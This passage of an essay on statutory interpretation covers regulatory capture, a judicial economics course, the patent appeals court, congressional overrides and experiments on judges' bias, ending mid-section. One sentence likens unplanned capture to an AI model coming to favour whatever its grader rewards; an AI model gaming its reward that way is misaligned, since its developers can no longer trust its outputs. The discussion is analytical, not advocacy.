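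A delegation can also be so open that it breaches the Constitution, which gives the power to legislate to Congress. The Supreme Court asks whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the agency's authority. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it applied this test to a statute that since 1996 has required telecommunications companies to pay into a fund. The fund subsidises "universal service" for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute describes this service as an "evolving level" that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to establish from time to time. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC set the companies' contribution at 25.2 per cent of the relevant revenue.

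According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the challengers argued that Congress may not announce aspirations and leave an agency to make the rules that carry them out. They wanted a numerical limit on how much money the FCC could raise. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a numerical cap could limit an agency less than words do, since a high enough cap would let the agency do almost anything. The statute already required the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for its programmes, which barred it from collecting more or less than they needed.

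The majority also denied that "evolving" let the FCC redefine universal service as it liked. The FCC could add new services, but only if they were affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by a substantial majority of residential customers. To reach this result, the Court had to treat each criterion as a binding condition, even though the statute's instruction to "consider the extent to which" a service is essential and widely used sounds like advice.

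One of these conditions depends on the share of households that buy a service, which changes from year to year. This lets the subsidies keep up with technology without giving the FCC full control of the pace, since the FCC cannot raise that share by reinterpreting a word.

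## Who influences the interpreters, and by how much?

Anyone with money at stake in how an open-ended term is interpreted, such as the companies that pay into the FCC's fund, has a reason to try to influence its interpreters. In Germany after 1933, the regime's lawyers publicly announced what they wanted "good faith" to mean. Usually, though, we have to infer such influence from rulings, which also change for other reasons.

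### Capture, disagreement, appointments and learning

Suppose a state's judges once held roofers careless for leaving ladders untied, but largely stopped doing so over ten years. The question may always have been close, so the result depended on who heard the case. A new governor may have kept a campaign promise to appoint judges who think courts ask too much of small businesses. The judges may have read a study showing that ties prevent few falls. Or an association of roofing companies may have gained influence over the judges and steered them towards rulings that save its members money. Only the last is capture, but the judges might write much the same opinions in all four situations.

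| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Judges were already divided, and their votes do not follow any outside group's interests |
| Appointments | New judges account for the change, while those who stayed vote as before |
| Learning | The same judges change their votes, stand by the change after hearing the best reply, and apply the lesson even when it hurts whoever taught it |
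| Capture | The change follows a group's interests even where the stated reasons point the other way, and the group worked to bring it about |

These explanations can overlap. An industry that controls the nominations can capture a court through appointments alone, even if every appointment is lawful. Voters can at least see who the judges are and replace the politicians who appointed them.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving that an industry has captured a government agency. They define regulatory capture as the repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest to the regulated industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry.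 The accuser should also show that the industry sought this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that an industry benefits from a regulation is not enough, since the agency may have made a mistake or the public may benefit as well.

Someone who accuses an interest group of steering a court's reading of an open-ended legal term can judge the reading against the drafters' aim instead of the public interest. The accuser must then choose whether to use the results the drafters expected or the purpose they had in mind. For example, rulings that excuse roofers from a safety requirement may depart from the results legislators expected and still serve their purpose of reducing falls at a bearable cost. Sometimes the drafters shared no aim, as when Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991 without agreeing on whether it applied to pending lawsuits.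 An interest group cannot steer a court away from a shared aim that never existed.

### Agencies and the industries they regulate

In 1971, the economist George Stigler published the best-known theory of how industries influence regulators. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, quote his thesis that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit, though they note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Stigler expected the winners to be groups that had a lot to gain and could organise easily. Suppose a licensing rule would keep out new competitors and so earn ten ladder makers an extra $1 million each, at a cost of $20 to each of a million customers. The customers would lose $20 million, twice what the ladder makers would gain. But each ladder maker would pay a lobbyist to win $1 million,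 while few customers would spend an afternoon writing letters to save $20.

Stigler also thought that a policy's announced goals could be misleading, and that its intended effects "should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss object that this makes capture far too easy to find. Almost any regulation leaves some people richer and others poorer, so a researcher who looks for winners is nearly certain to find them, as the economist Roger Noll warned. When large companies stopped asking for changes to OSHA's cotton dust standards after complying with them, one economist inferred that they valued the standards as a barrier to new competitors. He may have been right, but rules also survive because the public likes them or because American institutions make almost any law hard to change.

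Some of the historical evidence is also weak. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have repeatedly cited his letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Olney was only predicting how it would behave. According to Carpenter and Moss, the best-documented American case of capture is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry to the airline market, but they have doubts even about that case.

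They think some capture may be fairly common, but usually in a weak form that reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They reserve "strong capture" for cases where the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. They also admit that requiring proof of intent will cause researchers to miss some real cases; companies have little reason to leave such proof behind.

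### Choosing which cases the courts see

A group can change what an open term requires without influencing any judge. In *Afterword*, Galanter distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who take part in many similar lawsuits over time. He had used this distinction in a 1974 article to explain why "the 'haves' come out ahead". An injured worker wants compensation for one fall, while an insurer that handles hundreds of falls also cares about the rule the court will apply to the next one. The insurer can therefore "play for rules", as Epp describes it in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*.

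Suppose 100 workers sue their employers after falling from untied ladders, and one insurer defends all the claims. In twenty cases the employer had ignored repeated warnings, and an appeal court would probably condemn the practice in broad terms. The insurer offers these workers generous settlements, and they accept because they gain nothing from a precedent that helps others. In five other cases the worker had ignored an instruction to tie the ladder, and the insurer takes these to appeal. Each of the five rulings may be right on its facts. But later judges who look up what reasonable care requires will find five decisions for employers and none for workers, and honest judges will follow them.

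The insurer intended this result and acted to get it, so Carpenter and Moss's third requirement is easy to satisfy. The effect of such conduct on real courts is much harder to establish. Lempert objected in *A Classic at 25* that, a quarter of a century after Galanter's article, nobody had shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead. Researchers who read only published rulings miss the cases that settled before a ruling.

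### The judges who studied economics

Influence by persuasion is easier to measure when there are attendance records. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began teaching a two-week economics course to serving federal judges. It covered subjects such as supply and demand, property rights, monopoly and basic statistics, and the lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. The organisers paid for the judges' stay at a beachside hotel, largely with money from companies and pro-business foundations. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended, and the share reached almost half before the course ended in the late 1990s.

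Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, linked the attendance lists to about 200,000 appeal decisions and a million criminal sentences. Judges who signed up probably differed from those who never did, so they left the second group out of their main analysis. They compared each judge's rulings before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. In simplified form, their model is

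Y = judge + court-and-year + γ × after + error,

where Y is an outcome such as a vote, and "after" is 1 once the judge has taken the course and 0 before. The "judge" term removes lasting differences between judges, and the "court-and-year" term removes whatever affected the whole court at the time. What remains, γ, is the change associated with the course. Courts mostly assign cases to judges at random, so attenders and their colleagues should have faced similar cases. The timing of attendance was also partly accidental, because the organisers admitted judges in order of application and the course was oversubscribed from 1977 into the late 1980s.

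| Outcome | Estimated change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations in the short run, more in the early years |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 30 points in the short run, but only 5 in the lowest estimate |
| Conservative votes in other cases | No clear change |
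| Prison sentences, all crimes | Up about 6 points |
| Prison sentences, non-drug crimes | Up about 8 points |
| Prison sentences, drug crimes | Up about 4 points, not statistically significant |

The study measured language by how close an opinion's vocabulary was to terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". Statistical vocabulary did not increase, so the judges seem to have adopted the concepts of economics more than its techniques.

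To estimate the course's overall effect, Ash and colleagues multiplied their lowest estimate of its effect on conservative votes, 5 points, by the 40 per cent of appeal judges who attended. The result, 2 points, is a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. The same calculation with the short-run estimate of 30 points gives 12 points, more than half of the rise. The 30-point estimate comes from a small sample of hand-coded cases, and Ash and colleagues advise caution about it, but the gap between the two results shows how uncertain the total is.

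One weakness of the result on agencies is that judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. This earlier trend disappears in some analyses, such as when Ash and colleagues account for how many of a judge's peers had attended, but they cannot rule out that changing views led judges to sign up. The effects on language and agency votes also do not hold when the analysis gives more weight to busier courts and years. Because the comparison group also took the course, the method can detect only short-run effects, and only on the kind of judge who attends.

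The evidence is weakest on antitrust, the subject Manne's corporate donors cared about. The sample contained only about 100 cases, and most of the estimates are too noisy to interpret. Ash and colleagues listed more lenient antitrust enforcement among the effects in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, but they later removed it.

### Capture or education?

The funding makes Manne's course for judges look like capture. Manne recalled asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each in a letter that he "related... heavily to antitrust", and all eleven paid within weeks. He invited liberal economists to lecture, but George Priest, a regular teacher on the course, said that Manne confined them to safe topics: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". After taking the course, the judges ruled more often against the agencies that regulate business.

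Other evidence suggests that the course worked more like education. The lecturers taught mainstream economics, and judges appointed by both parties attended and praised it. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the organisers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". Judges also seem to have applied what they learned to criminal sentencing, although the donors had no obvious interest in sending more people to prison. The harsher sentences fit the economic theory that punishment deters crime, and the smaller effect on drug cases fits the views of Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs.

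An earlier study found that parties appealed antitrust decisions less often when the judge had this kind of training. That could mean the decisions were better, or that the losing parties expected the appeal judges to have taken the same course. Other judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions more often, though they might have done so if the opinions had improved.

More data of the same kind would not show whether the course taught the judges something or misled them. Suppose that judges ruled against an agency in 40 of every 100 cases before the course and in 56 afterwards. If the agency deserved to lose 56, the judges had learned something, and if it deserved to lose 40, the course had misled them. The estimated effect is 16 percentage points in both cases. To tell which happened, we need an independent account of which rulings were right. This is the first thing Carpenter and Moss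 ask for, but people who disagree about regulation will disagree about that too.

Accurate teaching can also mislead through what it leaves out. Ash and colleagues suggest that the judges could reasonably trust the lecturers, despite knowing their sponsors were biased, because academic standards committed the lecturers to reporting their results honestly. But those standards apply to the content of a lecture, not to the choice of lectures. Ash and colleagues think a course based on more recent research would be quite different. If judges who had taken Manne's course then took the newer one and went back to ruling as they had before both, that would be good reason to think the first course had been one-sided.

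### A court for patents

Another kind of evidence comes from 1982, when Congress changed which judges heard patent appeals. A patent owner can sue anyone who uses the invention without permission, and the person sued can reply that the patent is invalid, for example because the invention was obvious. Judges have a lot of discretion in deciding what is obvious. Before 1982, a dozen or so regional appeal courts reviewed trial courts' rulings on validity. Atkinson, Marco and Turner (2008), in *The Economics of a Centralized Judiciary*, found that in lawsuits brought by patent owners, trial courts upheld 25 per cent of patents in the least favourable region and 81 per cent in the most favourable. Until about 1977, owners tended to sue away from home if their local courts were unfavourable.

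In 1982 Congress sent nearly all patent appeals to the new Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit to make patent law more uniform and predictable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Patent Law and Innovation* (2003). The gap between regions narrowed, with rates of 64 to 83 per cent over the next two decades. But uniformity alone does not explain why the rates rose, because a single court could have been just as consistent at 40 per cent.

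*The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's Impact on Patent Litigation* (Henry and Turner, 2006) found that the new court was much less willing than its predecessors to affirm rulings that patents were invalid. Atkinson and colleagues report from the paper that the chance of a trial court upholding a patent rose by 26 percentage points in 1982, and the chance of appeal judges declining to affirm a finding of invalidity rose by 29 points in 1983. A separate estimate puts the increase in validity at 20 points. Part of the change came through interpretation. Judges were required by statute to presume that patents are valid, and the new court enforced a requirement of "clear and convincing evidence" to overcome that presumption. But the court was no more reluctant than earlier courts to affirm that a defendant had not infringed a patent, so owners whose patents were upheld could still lose.

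People who attribute the change to interest groups can cite the court's origins. In the 1970s patent lawyers told a commission on the appeal courts that inconsistent rulings were a serious problem, and supported this with a survey of 240 patent attorneys. The commission rejected a separate patent appeals court, but Congress created one after several more years of lobbying. Cato Unbound points out that pro-patent groups could then focus on appointments to 12 seats rather than to the whole federal appellate bench. *Judicial Specialization, Litigant Influence, and Substantive Policy*, a study of an earlier patent appeals court, had argued that specialised courts tend to be more open to influence from groups of litigants. *The Federal Circuit* (2010) recalls a similar warning that the selection of judges for specialised courts could be politically manipulated, though the people who gave it thought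 the danger might be exaggerated.

The other explanation is that judges who hear patent cases regularly understand them better, and that they corrected regional courts that had been too quick to find inventions obvious. Scherer (2006) casts doubt on this in *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States*, noting that the law became more favourable to patents just after economists had found that patents played a surprisingly small part in established companies' decisions to invest in research. Any better understanding the judges had did not come from those findings. But their job was to apply the patent statute, not to decide whether patents are worth having, so the findings do not show that they misread it.

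Validity rates had also shifted before any such court existed. Henry and Turner (2016), in *Across Five Eras*, found a fall around 1939 as well as the rise around 1983, so some of the later rise may have restored an older approach. Rogerson (2025), in *Technological Change and the Evolution of Patent Rights*, considers the theory that courts strengthen and weaken patents in response to waves of new technology. Such gradual adaptation may have contributed, but it does not easily explain a 26-point jump in the year the court opened.

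The law professor Paul Gugliuzza argues that the court has been captured by patent lawyers, not by patent owners or the companies they sue. Results on infringement are fairly balanced between owners and defendants, so neither side seems to control the court. The court has tried to widen the range of inventions that qualify for a patent, which encourages companies to apply for more. It has also protected owners who bring dubious claims, and it has left infringement uncertain enough that defendants have reason to fight. All of this makes work for lawyers. In return, judges with fixed salaries and life tenure get prestige, attention and invitations to conferences in places like Sea Island, Georgia.

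Gugliuzza says this may happen "consciously or not", much as training may lead an AI model to favour whatever its grader rewards without anyone having planned it. An unplanned change would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires the group to have sought it. His argument also relies heavily on who benefits, so it is open to Noll's objection to Stigler. Patent lawyers would have gained work if the court had read the statute correctly and this had made patents more valuable. They would also have gained work if companies had been inventing more, which is how some economists explain the surge in patent applications that began in the 1980s.

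## How can lawmakers correct an unfaithful reading?

Lawmakers can pass an *override*, a new statute that replaces a court's reading of an old one, much as contracting parties can reword their next agreement. A group that persuades judges to adopt its reading can therefore still lose in the legislature. But an override takes time and votes, and somebody has to notice the problem first, so much depends on earlier checks.

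### Checks inside the courts

An appeal works best against a mistake that one judge makes alone. If a trial judge holds that roofers need not tie their ladders on wet steel, the appeal judges can reverse the ruling. They are much less likely to do so if they share the trial judge's view, perhaps because they all took the same economics course. Somebody also has to pay for the appeal, and the highest court hears few cases. The US Supreme Court resolves only about a third of the legal disagreements between American appeal courts (Rinder 2026, *Resolving Circuit Splits*).

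Precedent slows the drift from one judge to the next, because a new judge who prefers a different policy must follow the old reading or explain why not. But it protects an unfaithful reading just as well as a faithful one. The Supreme Court is slower to overrule its readings of statutes than its other precedents because critics can go "across the street" and ask Congress to change the law, a phrase quoted in *The Conscious Congress* (Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo, 2015). This is a good reason only if Congress can act.

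Written reasons help others spot a bad reading. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre plant, discovered late in her career that she earned less than men in the same job. In 2007 the Supreme Court held five to four that she had sued too late, because the deadline ran from the original decisions about her pay. Justice Ginsburg's dissent invited Congress to correct the majority's "parsimonious reading", and Congress did so in 2009. *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) found that overrides were more common where the justices had been closely divided or a justice had asked for an override. Written reasons are less useful against judges who hide their motives, and juries usually give no reasons.

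### Who has to agree to an override

John Ferejohn and Barry Weingast, two political scientists, and William Eskridge, a law professor, developed the standard model of overrides in the early 1990s. It places the possible readings of a statute on a line, for example from 0, where the law requires no precautions on ladders, to 10, where it requires every possible precaution. Suppose the legislature that passed the statute meant 3. Years later, one chamber wants 4, the other wants 6, and the court wants 8. Each prefers readings closer to its own position, and both chambers must agree to any change.

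Lawmakers may be unable to correct an unfaithful reading if one chamber prefers it to the alternatives. In this example, the law starts at 3 on a policy scale, one chamber prefers 4, and the other prefers 6. If the court reads the statute as 8, both chambers would rather have 5 or 6, so they can agree on an override. If the court reads it as 6, the chamber at 4 would like a lower number, but the chamber at 6 already has what it wants and rejects every change. The court has then moved the law from 3 to 6 without being overridden.

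| The court reads the statute as | Changes that both chambers would prefer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as the drafters meant | Anything between 3 and 5 | Override |
| 4 | None | The reading stands |
| 6 | None | The reading stands |
| 7 | Anything between 5 and 7 | Override |
| 8 | Anything between 4 and 8 | Override |

If a court reads the statute faithfully, as 3, Congress will override it. A judge who wants to be faithful and expects Congress to respond would do best to choose 4. Which readings survive doesn't depend on what the drafters intended, so the table would be the same if they had meant 1 or 9. Overrides therefore protect what the present legislature wants. An AI developer that can retrain a model doesn't need a second chamber to agree, but it would also be enforcing its own present wishes.

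Lawmakers become less able to correct a court's reading as the two chambers' preferences move apart. If both chambers want 5, only a reading of 5 survives. If one wants 2 and the other wants 8, a court that prefers 8 can adopt that reading and it will survive. A faithful reading of 3 would survive too, so disagreement between the chambers gives more freedom to both faithful and wilful judges.

In the United States, the president can also block an override by vetoing it, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually stop one by *filibuster*, a refusal to let the debate end. Eskridge's version of the model includes the committees that decide whether a bill reaches a vote. Suppose the court reads the statute as 8 and the responsible committee wants 7. If the committee sends a bill to the floor, the chambers will amend it to something between 4 and 6, which is no closer to 7 than 8 is. The committee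 therefore has no reason to send a bill, and the court's reading stands.

For the same reason, judges should be careful about treating Congress's silence as approval, an inference that Judge Frank Easterbrook criticised. The chamber at 4 dislikes a reading of 6 but cannot change it, so its silence would not show that it approves.

The model predicts no overrides if judges always know where everyone stands and want to avoid being overridden, since the court would stop at 6 every time. Congress has passed hundreds of overrides, so judges must sometimes misjudge Congress, or read a statute as they think right and accept the consequences. The model is better at predicting what Congress does. Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford (2014), in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, studied overrides from 1946 to 1990 and found that Congress was more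 likely to override a decision the further that decision lay from the views of the legislators whose agreement a bill needed.

### Counting overrides

In 1991, Eskridge reported that Congress had overridden 121 of the Supreme Court's decisions about statutes between 1967 and 1990. Scholars had assumed that such overrides were rare. He and his assistants searched congressional committee reports for mentions of the Court's decisions about statutes, then checked whether the final law had changed the result or the rule.

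Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue*, applied the same method to later years and found that overrides fell steeply after 1991. Congress passed an average of 12 overrides per two-year term between 1975 and 1990, according to an account of his study on the Constitutional Accountability Center's website. Hasen blamed the growing distance between the parties and argued that it gives the Court power at Congress's expense, whether or not the justices want it.

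Christiansen and Eskridge suspected that the method had stopped working, because committee reports after the 1980s discussed court decisions much less. They also checked every Supreme Court decision from 1964 to 2010 in Westlaw, a legal database that marks decisions superseded by a later statute. About half of the results were not overrides, but the rest included most of the overrides after 1990. In all, they counted 286 overrides of 275 decisions.

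| Decade | Overrides | Median years from decision to override |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 68 | 3.8 |
| 1980s | 75 | 4.4 |
| 1990s | 104 | 4.7 |
| 2000s | 28 | 7.8 |

By this count, overrides peaked in the 1990s, though two statutes, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and a 1996 law on terrorism and the death penalty, account for 26 of the overridden decisions. Overrides fell after 1998. Westlaw often takes years to mark a decision as overridden, so the study is probably missing some overrides from its last few years, but Christiansen and Eskridge did not think there were enough of these to explain the decline.

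They also doubted Hasen's explanation, because the parties were already moving apart in the 1990s, when overrides were increasing. They thought the reason was instead that Congress spent more of its time after 2001 on terrorism, taxes and health care, where courts had made fewer decisions that Congress might want to reverse.

Hasen and James Buatti answered that many of the extra overrides were "unconscious", meaning that Congress had changed the law without showing awareness of the Court's decision. Christiansen and colleagues replied that the total matters more because it shows whose preferences prevail, and that a bill's sponsor may have political reasons not to mention the Court. They are probably right about measuring power, but counting only conscious overrides is more useful for measuring fidelity, since a legislature that has not noticed a reading can hardly be judging whether it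 was faithful.

Even the narrower count includes many overrides that have little to do with the drafters. Christiansen and Eskridge call an override *restorative* if Congress says that the Court misread the earlier law, and only a small minority qualify. Most update old policy; one 2005 statute displaced a decision from 1806. When Congress claims to restore an old meaning, its members are usually interpreting a law that other people passed. The beneficiaries also tend to be organised. Federal agencies visibly took part in 70 per cent of the overrides and got what they wanted in three-quarters of those, while very few overrides helped prisoners or the poor.

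### Since 2011

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the years after 2011. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court narrowed the protection against harassment at work, the kind of ruling that Congress used to override. Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to recover, but they wrote that if Congress left *Vance* alone for the rest of the decade, as it then did, this would support the view that the decline was a long-term trend.

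Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) says 2009 was the last time Congress passed a law in direct response to a Supreme Court ruling, the one in Ledbetter's case. Christiansen and Eskridge would put the date later, because they also count provisions inside larger laws, such as the 2010 reform of financial regulation. Agreement between the parties no longer seems to be enough to pass such a law. Since 2010, when the Court began narrowing what can be patented, members of both parties have repeatedly introduced bills to change the rules, but all of them have stalled.

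A low number of overrides does not by itself show that the check has failed, because judges may have become better at reading statutes faithfully. But the stalled patent bills suggest that Congress cannot act. Christiansen and Eskridge thought agencies would fill the gap by reinterpreting statutes with the Court's acquiescence, but the Court has since largely ruled that out in *Loper Bright*.

Some reformers want to make overrides easier. Christiansen and Eskridge proposed that if six justices referred a question to Congress and the committees approved a bill, both chambers should vote on it without a filibuster. The Supreme Court Review Act, a bill that Bruhl (2023) analyses, would create a similar fast track. Either procedure would help when a minority of senators is blocking a change that both chambers want, but not when the chambers disagree about what the law should be.

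### Do courts follow an override?

An override is a new text that judges have to find and interpret. *Communication Breakdown* (Widiss 2020) describes a study by Widiss and Brian Broughman that compared Supreme Court decisions the Court had later overruled, decisions Congress had overridden, and similar decisions that neither had disturbed. For each decision, they subtracted the number of negative citations in other courts from the number of approving or neutral ones. This figure dropped quickly after an overruling. After an override it fell only gradually, at much the same pace as for the undisturbed decisions, and most overridden precedents were still widely cited as good law ten years later.

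Citation counts cannot show that a particular court made a mistake, because an override may replace only part of a decision. However, Widiss and Broughman still found a gap in citations when they compared equally broad overrulings and overrides. They did not find that the judges' politics explained it. Widiss attributes much of the gap to legal databases, which rely on later judgments to identify outdated decisions and take more than four years on average to flag an override.

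Courts sometimes keep applying a reading that Congress has overridden, even when the override is famous. In 2008 Congress expressly rejected the Supreme Court's narrow reading of "disability" in the main disability discrimination law. Several years later, Widiss found that courts were still applying the old decisions fairly regularly. Some did not mention the new statute, and others mentioned it but still applied the part of the old reading that it had replaced. In an earlier article, *Identifying Congressional Overrides Should Not Be This Hard* (Widiss, 2014), she suggested that Congress name the affected precedents in the text of the new law.

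### Instructions written in advance

Lawmakers can also try to prevent a bad reading. *Rules of construction*, which tell courts how to read a statute, are aimed at honest judges whose method differs from the one the drafters assumed. In 1991, for example, Congress changed what workers had to prove in some cases under its main job discrimination law but left the separate age discrimination law alone. The Supreme Court later inferred that Congress had chosen a different standard for age. Widiss thinks this reads too much into how Congress works. Christiansen and Eskridge suggest that Congress could enact a rule telling judges not to draw such inferences, though judges would still have to interpret that rule.

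An expiry date helps when the legislature is deadlocked. If the ladder statute lapses after ten years and the law then returns to 0, the chamber at 4, which could do nothing about a reading of 6, can refuse to renew the old words. Both chambers would rather renew the statute on some terms than lose it, so they have a reason to bargain, and the court's reading no longer stands if they fail to agree. When Congress renewed temporary parts of the Voting Rights Act in 2006, it used the same statute to override two Supreme Court decisions. But the renewed law again reflects what the present chambers want, and a good law may lapse because they cannot agree on terms.

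Agencies can exploit a divided legislature as courts can, by adopting a reading of 6 and keeping it. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast concluded in the late 1980s that lawmakers who want their bargain to last should use procedures to control an agency before it acts. If an agency must announce its plans, take comments and hold hearings, the groups that supported the statute learn of a new policy early enough to call on their allies in Congress before it takes effect.

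Procedures can also favour one side permanently. Employers have the advantage if the ladder agency must prove that a precaution is affordable before requiring it, and workers have it if manufacturers must prove that a new ladder is safe before selling it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast called this "stacking the deck", and it can preserve the balance of a compromise after the people who made it have left office. Of all these checks, it comes closest to protecting the original bargain. But it does so by fixing which groups are heard, and those groups may want something different in thirty years. The procedures also need interpreting, as the dispute over a "detailed" environmental statement for the Utah railway showed.

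### Do independent judges enforce the old bargain?

William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1975 that independent courts help laws outlast the legislatures that passed them. They saw legislation as a deal in which an interest group offers votes and money for a favourable law. Suppose a licensing law is worth $1 million a year to a ladder maker. If judges did whatever the current legislature wanted, the law might be worthless after the next election in two years, so the ladder maker would pay at most $2 million for it. If independent judges enforced it for twenty years, it would be worth up to $20 million, ignoring interest. Legislators can therefore ask more for their laws when judges are independent, which gives self-interested politicians a reason to leave judges alone.

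Judicial independence means that today's politicians cannot easily punish a judge for a ruling. It does not give the judge a reason to apply a law as the legislature that passed it had understood it, though Landes and Posner assumed that independent judges would do so. On the line from 0 to 10, a court that obeyed the present chambers would read the ladder statute as something between 4 and 6. An independent court could safely read it as 3 if it wanted to follow the drafters, but it would be just as free to try for 8.

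Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, object that the theory ignores collective action problems among both legislators and judges. For instance, judges as a group might gain from a reputation for honouring old bargains, but a judge who prefers 8 gets that result at once and bears only a small part of the damage to the group's reputation.

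Courts rarely refuse outright to enforce a statute. Emenaker, in *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides*, counts 167 acts of Congress that the Supreme Court struck down between 1791 and 2010, nearly 60 per cent of them since 1960. This low total gives Landes and Posner some support. But a judge who wants to escape an old bargain seldom needs to strike down the statute, because the judge can interpret its words to require something different.

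The federal judges who took Henry Manne's economics course had life tenure, so Congress could not have made them rule against agencies more often, but they appear to have done so after two weeks of lectures. German judges in 1923 were independent enough to defy their government over the currency and set aside the text of a statute. After 1933 they lost much of that independence, and many read the civil code as the new regime wished.

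## Are more capable interpreters more faithful?

Lawmakers would need fewer overrides if judges became more faithful as they became more capable. Indirect normativity rests on a similar hope, because it hands the hard intellectual work to a system that can do it better than its developers. Written out, the hope is an argument with three premises:

1. The drafters' words pick out something definite.
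2. A more capable interpreter finds it more reliably.
3. The interpreter wants to apply what it finds.

A more capable interpreter's readings will be more faithful if all three conditions hold. Hart's toy car example shows that words do not always refer to something definite. Even when they do, the conclusion still depends on the interpreter's skill and motives, both of which researchers have tested in people.

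Greater ability makes a judge more faithful to a statute only if she is trying to be faithful. Suppose there are 100 cases in which a judge dislikes the result that a faithful reading would give. An honest judge of ordinary ability works out the faithful reading in 70 of them and applies it, while a more able one does so in 90. A wilful judge understands the statute perfectly but follows it only when she cannot think of a respectable argument for the result she prefers. If a wilful judge of ordinary ability finds such an argument in 30 cases, she also rules faithfully in 70. A more able wilful judge finds one in 80 cases and rules faithfully in 20. The honest and wilful judges of ordinary ability have the same record, so nobody could tell from it which of them would become more faithful with greater ability.

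### Water in the desert

Research on political disagreement gives some reason to worry about clever judges. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, cite several studies in which the people best at analytical reasoning were the most divided about subjects such as climate change and gun control. They seem to use their skill to defend what their own group believes. A large sample of state judges averaged 1.23 out of 3 on a standard test of such reasoning, compared with about 0.65 for the general public. One might therefore expect judges to be especially good at talking themselves into the verdicts they like.

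Kahan and colleagues asked 253 American state judges, 800 members of the public, more than 200 lawyers and at least 250 law students to rule on two short cases. In one, a law forbade people to leave "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who meant to drink it themselves while building a border fence. The legal question was the same in both versions.

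In the other case, a police officer leaked confidential information when he warned a family planning centre that a job applicant was on the opposing side of the abortion debate. The centre offered abortion services in one version and counselled women against abortion in the other. The officer did not know that a statute prohibited the leak. The statute punished officials who "knowingly" violated the ban, and participants had to decide whether his ignorance was a defence.

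Participants then answered questions about their values. Among members of the public who favoured traditional authority and individual self-reliance, 77 per cent ruled against the aid workers and 41 per cent against the fence builders. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52 per cent ruled against the aid workers and 74 per cent against the fence builders. Kahan and colleagues combined the two cases to estimate how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values.

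| Group | Estimated shift, in percentage points | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges' result does not rule out a small bias. Kahan and colleagues calculate that it fits a true shift of zero 20 times better than a shift of 10 points, but only 2.7 times better than a shift of 5 points. The judges also agreed with one another more than the public did. In every version, clear majorities of judges found that the water containers were not debris and that the officer was guilty.

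The same judges were as divided as everyone else when they rated the dangers of global warming or legal marijuana, so their neutrality in the legal cases did not come from a general ability to set their politics aside. Kahan and colleagues credit what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained ability to recognise which features of a dispute matter legally. Lawyers did about as well as judges, which suggests that the neutrality comes from legal training and experience rather than from serving as a judge.

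This supports the premise that skill makes an interpreter more reliable, but only for the specialised skill of reading law. It also shows that most of the judges agreed, which is weaker than showing that they were right. Kahan and colleagues chose provisions whose meaning dictionaries and grammar could not settle, and no legislature had said what it meant by "debris" in such a case, so there was no faithful answer to compare with the majority's reading.

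Kahan and colleagues also chose cases in which political values had no proper role, but many open-ended standards require a judgment about values. In an earlier experiment by Richard Redding and N. Dickon Reppucci, judges kept their politics out of a ruling on whether to admit evidence about the death penalty, but tended to follow their politics on whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues do not count this as bias, since the constitutional question calls for a moral judgment. That is a fair defence of the judges, but it does little to help a drafter who writes "cruel" or "reasonable", because the result still depends on the values of whoever decides.

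### The general's appeal

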